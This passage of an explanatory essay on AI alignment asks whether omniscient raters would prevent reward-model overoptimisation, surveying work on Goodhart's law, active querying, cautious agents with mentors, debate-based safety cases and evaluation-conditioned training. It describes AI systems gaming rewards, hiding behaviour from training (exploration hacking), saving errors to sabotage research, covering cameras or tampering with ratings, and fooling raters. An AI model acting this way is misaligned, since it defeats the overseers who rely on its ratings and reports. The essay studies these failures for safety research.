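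The paper lists as its main limitation that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. This makes the experiment useful for the question about omniscient raters, because omniscience would remove that mismatch, and overoptimisation occurred without it. The paper also warns that its policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so stronger ones might not follow the same curves.

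### How slowly more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the improvement can never be more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. A policy that has barely moved can't have improved much, however good its information, and a policy with few labels can't identify very good answers, however far it moves.

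In the most favourable case, every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt, so p is 1. The limit is then 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 37%. Doubling the limit from 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons, the number of examples Tyre imagined giving to an AI.

The proof gives the same limit whether the rater always picks the better answer or sometimes picks the worse one, with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Perfectly consistent labels may help a policy get closer to the limit, but they don't raise it.

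However, the model also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models generalise, so the limit might have grown faster for them. To check, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the largest improvement that any amount of optimisation could achieve closely followed the square root of ln M, with fits explaining 95% to 99% of the variation. The trend persisted when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

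### How a tiny error becomes a large loss

A reward model's average error depends on which answers it has to score. Let L₁ be its average error on answers from the original policy, which supplied the training data, and L₂ its average error on answers from the optimised policy. Then

L₂ = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁)

Using correct labels and collecting more of them both help to reduce L₁. The term in brackets depends on how much the answers have changed and how the reward model scores the new ones. It can stay large even when L₁ is close to zero.

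Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited labels, the best reward model for the original policy is usually not the best one for the optimised policy. They assume that the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward exactly, which they think is generally the case. Training makes such a model most accurate on the answers that are most common in its data, at the expense of accuracy on others. As the policy changes, different answers become common, and a different trade-off would be better.

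Limited data can cause the same problem in a reward model that could represent the true reward perfectly. Suppose the worth of a language model's ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. But one answer in 10,000 is of a different kind, worth −10, and the reward model gives it a score of 2. This reward model would still rank 99.98% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens when it picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

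| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Average score from reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.09 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.63 | −5.95 |

In the last row, the regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) is nearly 7, although the reward model's average error on the original answers is only about 0.001. Fluri, Lang and colleagues study this problem in a paper subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

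An omniscient rater would have rejected any of these rare answers, but with 1,000 comparisons there is an 82% chance that the rater never saw one. With 100,000 comparisons, the rater would see about 20, and the reward model would probably learn to avoid them. Another bad kind might still occur once in 10 million answers. Covering a kind that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many labels, but the KL divergence needed to reach it rises by only about 2.3 nats. This is roughly why the logarithm of M appears in the limit Aouad and colleagues prove, and why they recommend letting the allowed divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm.

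### Is Goodhart's law about generalisation or approximation?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth summed up the difference between small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere by saying that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation.

If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, the option it ranks highest is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because its score for the top-ranked option can be 0.1 too high and its score for the best option 0.1 too low. Further optimisation cannot push the loss above 0.2. In the example with the rare answers, the average error was much smaller than 0.1, but the largest was 12, so the 0.2 limit does not apply.

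Wentworth added that larger errors in an approximation are sometimes acceptable where both the approximation and the true value are very low. A reward model that scores a disaster at −50 instead of −5,000 does no harm if the policy would avoid the disaster either way.

Tyre gave a counterexample from ordinary life. At 20, Tyre decided to maximise the number of pages read per day and predictably ended up reading lighter, faster books. The measure failed, but light books were familiar, so this wasn't a failure to generalise to new cases. Tyre seems right that the bad cases needn't be exotic. But the page count was badly wrong about light books, which were easy to find, and a measure that is approximately right everywhere can't be badly wrong about any kind of book.

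A commenter who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas objected that hard optimisation doesn't always go wrong, even when the errors have no upper limit. In this commenter's model, the score U is the true value V plus an error X. Whether selecting for a very high U also gives a high V depends on how quickly extreme values of V and X become rare.

The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains the idea with two cases. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a high total usually comes from a moderate amount of each. Selecting harder then keeps improving the true value, but by less than the total rises. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, almost every very high total comes from a huge error, and in the limit the selected option is no better on average than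 a random one.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended this to RLHF. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can get an enormous score while staying extremely close to the original policy. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of +10,000. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand attempts raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, so a penalty on divergence would barely offset the gain. If the errors and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit.

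Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of texts and also searched for unusually high-scoring ones. The results were consistent with light tails. Giving the best text from their search as 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, though the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors, and the researchers think the errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

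The effect of optimising a reward model depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the true value. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, and that the standard deviation is 1 for the true value and 2 for the error. Options with a score of 10 then have an average true value of 2, and those with a score of 20 have an average of 4. Now suppose the reward model becomes perfect for every option whose true value is more than 1 away from the average, and keeps its old errors for the rest. A score of 20 now almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a huge error, and the average true value stays below 1 however high the score. Hard optimisation therefore gives a worse result than before, even though no error has grown and many have disappeared.

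Another commenter on the dialogue rejected treating the score as the true value plus an error, because this assumes that the true value is part of the score in every situation, when the two may be unrelated outside the training data. The first commenter agreed that independence was the weakest assumption but thought the sum was natural when the score leaves out something that matters only outside the training data.

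A reviewer of the essay similarly objected that smiles usually indicate happy people, but would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. The reviewer also suggested a more realistic model, in which the system learns an approximation to the score and optimises that. The gap between the approximation and the score could then cause further trouble. With an omniscient rater, only the gap between the approximation and the score would remain.

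The robot experiments fit this criticism well. The error in the reaching robot's learned reward grew with speed, which the policy could control. Such errors arise systematically from how the reward model generalised, so treating them as independent noise would be misleading. The argument about tails shows that a wrong reward needn't lead to disaster, but it gives little reassurance when a policy can control what causes the error.

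### Retraining as the policy changes

If overoptimisation happens because the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, developers can update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this with fresh labels. If reinforcement learning covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

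Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit without new labels. Their method trains the policy for a while, then retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each of the two answers in a comparison, the weight is 3 × 3 = 9. If it has become half as likely to write each, the weight is ¼. With enough data, the retraining then favours accuracy on the answers the new policy is likely to write over accuracy on other answers.

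They tested this with a gold model as the rater. The figures below show how often the gold model rated a policy's answer above a reference answer, after standard reinforcement learning and after three rounds of their method.

| Task and language model | Standard | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
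| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the method raised the rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less clear that the new weights caused the improvement. The method also changes the penalty on KL divergence, so that each round keeps the policy close to its previous version instead of the original one. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers also flattened the weights heavily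 by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison that had become a million times more likely would then count only about 1.4% more. This correction was mild but not meaningless, because the probability of a whole text can change by far more than a factor of a million.

Reweighting the old labels can't add information they lack. If no comparison included a spoon behind someone's head, there is no such comparison to give more weight to, so a rater has to judge new behaviour.

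Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect such judgements where they are most likely to be useful. They start with a hand-written reward function, such as one that rewards a high average speed in traffic. A policy could exploit this by blocking motorway ramps so that the cars already on the motorway move faster. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward and asks a rater to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. It then learns a correction to the reward and repeats the process with a new policy, so each round tests the reward on whatever the latest policy has learned to exploit.

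Even a correct comparison doesn't determine how to change the reward. If the rater prefers the reference policy's behaviour but the current reward function scores the other behaviour higher, the correction could raise the reference behaviour's score or lower the other's. The method is initially biased towards lowering the other's score, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually err by scoring some behaviour too highly. It relaxes this bias in later rounds in case the assumption is false. With simulated raters, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch.

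## What has to be added to omniscient raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose what to show their raters by looking at what the latest policy had learned to exploit. Developers with omniscient raters would also need a way to choose cases, because these raters could judge any case correctly but would judge only the cases they were shown. One option is for the learner to find the cases it can't yet judge and send them to the raters.

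### Learners that ask when they are unsure

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that can output "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. All their other answers must be right, apart from a small chance of failure, and there must be a limit on how often they output "I don't know". The simplest version starts with a list of every rule it considers possible. If all the remaining rules agree on a case, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and uses the correct answer to remove the rules that were wrong. This removes at least one rule each time, so a learner that starts with 90 rules outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times.

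In one of their examples, ten people drink at the same bar. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless one particular peacemaker is there too. There are 90 ways to assign the two roles, which gives 90 possible rules, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict which groups will fight, although 1,024 groups are possible.

If this learner can ask an omniscient rater, the lemma of Friedl and colleagues doesn't apply to it, because the learner never has to choose between two goals that fit its data. It keeps both and asks the rater as soon as it meets a case where they conflict.

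Better questions would also have helped the assistant that misread Alice's flight bookings. If a score is a weighted sum and the answers are exact, a learner needs at most one answer per weight. Alice had three weights, and all three would have been determined if she had scored the flights in her first booking at −10, −12 and −13 instead of just choosing one.

The guarantee fails if the right rule isn't on the list, since the remaining rules may then all agree on a wrong answer. The number of questions can also be very large. Suppose there are 40 possible conditions, and a plan is acceptable only if it meets every condition in some unknown subset of them. A learner that guesses "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes. A learner that must ask whenever it is unsure may need about a million questions (on the order of 2^20). The guesser's mistakes are all rejections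 of good plans, so in this case guessing cautiously may be better than asking.

Neural networks don't store a list of every goal that fits their data, but developers can approximate one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several functions that all fit the labels but differ from one another, then chooses between them using labels for the new examples that best distinguish them. Those examples have to come from the data available, so if everyone in a new collection of picnic photographs is conscious, the method can't test whether consciousness matters.

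*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* presents a method for finding distinguishing cases without anyone knowing beforehand what they are or what the wrong goal is. The method concentrates training on the game levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and an agent with the wrong goal will fall short on levels that distinguish it from the right one. This assumes that the reward is reliable on those unusual levels and that developers can reach them before deployment. Omniscient raters would ensure only the first of these.

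For language models, Liu and colleagues describe choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem, in which developers have a limited number of ratings and want each to be as informative as possible. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of answers with nearly equal rewards for rating, because these are the most ambiguous. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge during policy training, and an omniscient rater could take that judge's place.

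But a reward model can be confidently wrong. The reaching robot's reward model scored spinning far above good behaviour, so a search for near-ties would have missed that pair. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call measuring uncertainty a key challenge for large reward models, and propose a method that updates its uncertainty estimate after each answer. Choosing comparisons carefully may also be little better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two approaches in modern language models, using the same number of labels for each, and found random choice hard to beat. One reason may be that the candidate answers came from the current policy, so even a random sample was varied and relevant.

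### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that acts in the world can do damage before it knows enough to ask a good question. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent that combines asking with caution. It assigns probabilities to models of how the world works and what earns reward. It considers enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It can also let a mentor choose the next action. It is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than its own cautious plan would, and always does if every plan's worst-case reward is zero.

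Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it lets the mentor choose an action falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, the agent comes to favour the first.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Suppose the event is covering the camera that watches the magic box. One possible model matches the true one, except that reward stays at zero forever once something covers the camera. Both models make the same predictions until that happens, so no earlier observation can be evidence against the false one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that model, its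 worst-case estimate of the reward after covering the camera is zero, so it will do something else or hand over to the mentor. It is useful here that the data can't distinguish the two models, because this keeps the agent careful.

The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / w

where β is the share of its belief that the agent takes into account and w is the gloomy model's initial weight. If w is one in a billion, getting the chance of failure below 1% requires a β within 10^−11 of 1. An agent that cautious might need its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, though they suggest that a period in which only the mentor acts could make w much larger in practice.

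The theorem protects people only from events that the mentor wouldn't cause either. An omniscient mentor with the right values would never cause a disaster by mistake, so omniscience and pessimism complement each other. However, the theorem holds only if the true model is on the agent's list, and nobody could compute the agent's choices unless that list were very simple. The proof also concerns an agent designed to plan for reward, but training may produce a policy that pursues something else.

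### Rating that continues during use

Developers could also accept that a deployed system will make mistakes, and keep rating and retraining it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond vault, worked out when this is enough in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. The system may do badly on new kinds of cases until developers retrain it on them, but the total harm from these mistakes stays small.

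Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano argues that with a perfect objective, the system's total shortfall from an aligned one would be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

If a decision can lose at most 1 point and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, the limit on total loss over a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 points, ignoring a constant factor. That is 0.1 points per decision, and it falls to 0.01 over 100 million decisions.

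An omniscient rater would supply the perfect objective that the argument assumes. Christiano says that nobody can actually compute this objective, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Even with an omniscient rater, developers would have to find every case where the learned and intended goals diverge before deployment, unless rating continued afterwards. With continued rating, a CoinRun agent that encountered a misplaced coin after deployment would miss it, get a low rating, and eventually learn to go for coins.

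Omniscience would also deal with a danger that Christiano sees even when stakes are low. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks serious. Omniscient raters would recognise each of them.

The mathematical result holds only for convex learning problems, in which following the slope downhill always leads to the best solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, though Christiano expects a similar limit to apply to neural networks. The definition of low stakes also excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people, so the argument rests on the assumption that systems don't tamper with the ratings.

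### The same argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Because its work may be too hard for people to judge directly, the developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge modelled on human judgement decides who is right. They continue this training while the system is in use.

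The safety case depends on four claims, and an omniscient rater in place of the debate would make only one of them easy.

| Claim | With an omniscient rater |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to do about as well as it can by the reward | Still needs evidence, because the system may never have tried some well-rewarded behaviour |
| Doing well by the reward means making few mistakes | True if the ratings are recorded correctly |
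| The error rate stays low during use | Still needs continued rating and retraining |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Depends on what the system is able to do |

The first claim would fail if the AI avoided some behaviour so that training couldn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. They add that evidence of thorough exploration is much more useful when developers can trust the reward, so omniscient raters would make solving this problem more worthwhile.

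The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious damage. Suppose the AI takes 200 actions in a run, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions, the chance of sabotage in a run is about two in a million. If one is enough, the chance is 18%.

A hostile AI might save its errors for a single run, so assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Buhl and colleagues assume that any remaining error could be the worst possible, and they reset the data centre to make it harder for the AI to build up errors across runs. They accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where retraining after an irreversible mistake comes too late.

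### When one mistake is too many

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain why a low average error rate isn't enough. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. They therefore design their learner to keep the total risk low, and they let it query a mentor about what to do.

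They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor would always avoid catastrophe, so it applies to an omniscient mentor too.

The learner can do much better under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The other, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The learner can then ask less and less often, while its total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the period gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic idea, with the agent acting alone in situations close to ones it has asked about and asking for help in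 others.

This learner receives no rewards, only the mentor's choices, so it has no reward to tamper with. Its weak point is how it judges which situations are similar. A vault holding a diamond and one holding a perfect fake look almost identical on camera but require different actions. Local generalisation needs a way of describing situations so that small differences in the description never matter much, and an omniscient mentor's answers don't supply one.

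### A rater that checks every output

The problem of irreversible mistakes would disappear if an omniscient rater approved every output before anyone used it. Mathematicians already have something close to this for proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can train an AI to write such proofs by rewarding it for each one the program accepts.

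The checker checks only whether a proof establishes a given statement, but barring bugs, it is always right about that. Developers don't need a learned reward model, so nothing has to generalise from old ratings to new proofs. The AI itself may still generalise badly, but if its methods fail on a new kind of problem, the checker rejects its proofs and nobody relies on them.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement says what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts lists, and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would exclude that program, but someone has to notice that this requirement is missing. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any conclusion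 follows from them.

The mistake in these cases happens when translating an intention into a formal statement, before any checking begins. A fully omniscient rater would judge the translation too. Buhl and colleagues point out that people can probably verify many AI outputs directly in fields like mathematics, but they also want answers to questions that nobody can check this way, such as which line of research to pursue.

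### Raters who know what the AI knows

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre fell back on asking only that the AI know nothing its raters don't. Wentworth thought problems would remain even then, including that "Oversight Misses 100% Of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think".

Suppose developers ask an AI to design a cheap paint, and the AI never considers whether the fumes are poisonous. The raters can read all its thoughts but will find nothing about fumes, and if they don't think of the question themselves, they will approve the paint. An omniscient rater would know the fumes were poisonous and reject the paint, regardless of what the AI had considered.

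Training could then make the problem worse. If the AI thinks about fumes and finds that they are poisonous, the raters learn this too and mark the design down, but if it doesn't think about them, the same design gets a good rating. Training therefore rewards the AI for not thinking about effects that people would object to. It could also still reward habits that fool the raters without any thought behind them, as the simulated robot's empty-handed grasp probably did.

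Knowledge parity therefore removes deliberate deception, but errors that neither the raters nor the model has noticed may become more common as training selects for them. Parity also doesn't make the raters wise, because people who know all the relevant facts can still reach different conclusions depending on how someone frames an argument or what they happen to have read.

In 2025, Google DeepMind set out a similar aim, which it calls amplified oversight. AI systems help people judge an output, so that their verdict is as close as possible to the one they would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it. Debate is one way to attempt this, because each debater gains by pointing out what the other omitted.

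The evidence for debate so far is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments have found that it makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but not when the debaters have little or no such advantage. Debate can also fail when both debaters know an argument contains a flaw but neither has the computing power to find it. Even if they shared all their knowledge with the judge, the judge still wouldn't know where the flaw was. Buhl and colleagues hope that such arguments will lose in a newer form of debate, in which one AI breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other gives a probability for each.

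### Telling the model who is rating it

Developers who can't get perfect raters can at least tell the AI how its raters are imperfect. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to every training example. When the model is in use, they replace this with a description of an ideal evaluator, which the model never encountered in training. They hope the model will learn how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator and apply that pattern to the ideal evaluator.

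In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on articles with a strong or moderate progressive or conservative slant. The prompt for each article named its slant. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED" on 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same political topic from opposite sides. They also trained one comparison model without labels and another with the same labels in random order, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

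In the second experiment, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. A label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, which determined the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. This reward ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, while rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1. In the test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

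| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on political topics | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| False-positive rate for wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled labels didn't, so the model was using the labels' content. In the political experiment, however, correct labels undid slightly less than half of the damage from the slanted articles. The original model was still the most even-handed, though it also refused to answer far more often. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles graded the results, so it may have favoured a familiar style.

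Harris and colleagues trained nine copies of the model on sums, differing only in the random seed. Six learned to follow the labels, and three went on agreeing with users. The step to an ideal evaluator was also fairly small. Rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it for any suggestibility below 1, so the model had practised honesty with the less suggestible evaluators in training, and an evaluator with no suggestibility only continued that pattern. Going from ordinary human raters to one who understands everything a very capable AI does would be a much bigger step.

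Evaluation-conditioned training is an attempt to choose whom the model simulates if it becomes a simulator, like one of the two reporters in the vault. A model that accurately simulated an omniscient evaluator would give true answers. But the model can only simulate its own idea of such an evaluator, and if that idea is wrong, no rating in training will correct it.

The method is therefore mainly a substitute for omniscient raters. If the raters were omniscient, there would be no mistakes to label, and a model that had learned to optimise for high recorded ratings would still do so. A label might still provide information that the ratings don't, such as that the rater cares whether the people at a picnic are conscious. Harris and colleagues didn't test such labels, and their experiments involve only short, single-step tasks.

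### Working on what is inside the AI

Wentworth would use the access to an AI's thoughts that Tyre's fallback requires to set the AI's goal directly. He imagines that the AI's planning takes one of its internal concepts as a target, as a computer program takes an input. Developers who could find the AI's concept of happiness could then make it the target. He thinks this might turn out all right even if the AI's concept only roughly matched the human one.

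Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it covers training that depends only on an AI's behaviour, and two AIs that behave identically in training can still differ internally. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future researchers use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to provide feedback. Buhl and colleagues also strongly expect that developers will need new methods of this kind to rule out exploration hacking.

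Omniscient raters could provide such feedback if developers asked them to rate the AI's reasons as well as its actions. For example, Wentworth's AI avoids putting simulated raters in mechanical suits only because the real raters would object, so its behaviour deserves a high rating but its reasons deserve a low one. Unlike ratings of behaviour alone, ratings of its reasons would count against the goal of getting high recorded ratings even if the AI never successfully tampered with them.

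Reinforcement learning might still fail to remove the goal. If the AI pursues recorded ratings in every attempt, raters will give every attempt the same low rating for its reasons, and training will have nothing better to reinforce. Developers would then have to change the network more directly, as Wentworth proposes.

Without omniscient raters, developers have to find out what an AI believes. Harris and colleagues cite research in which a language model's internal activity helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. Friedl and colleagues caution that some AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

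A probe trained on labelled statements can also fail in the same way as the reporter in the vault, by detecting what people would believe instead of what is true. To prevent this, developers need correct labels for statements that would fool people. Omniscient raters could supply those labels.
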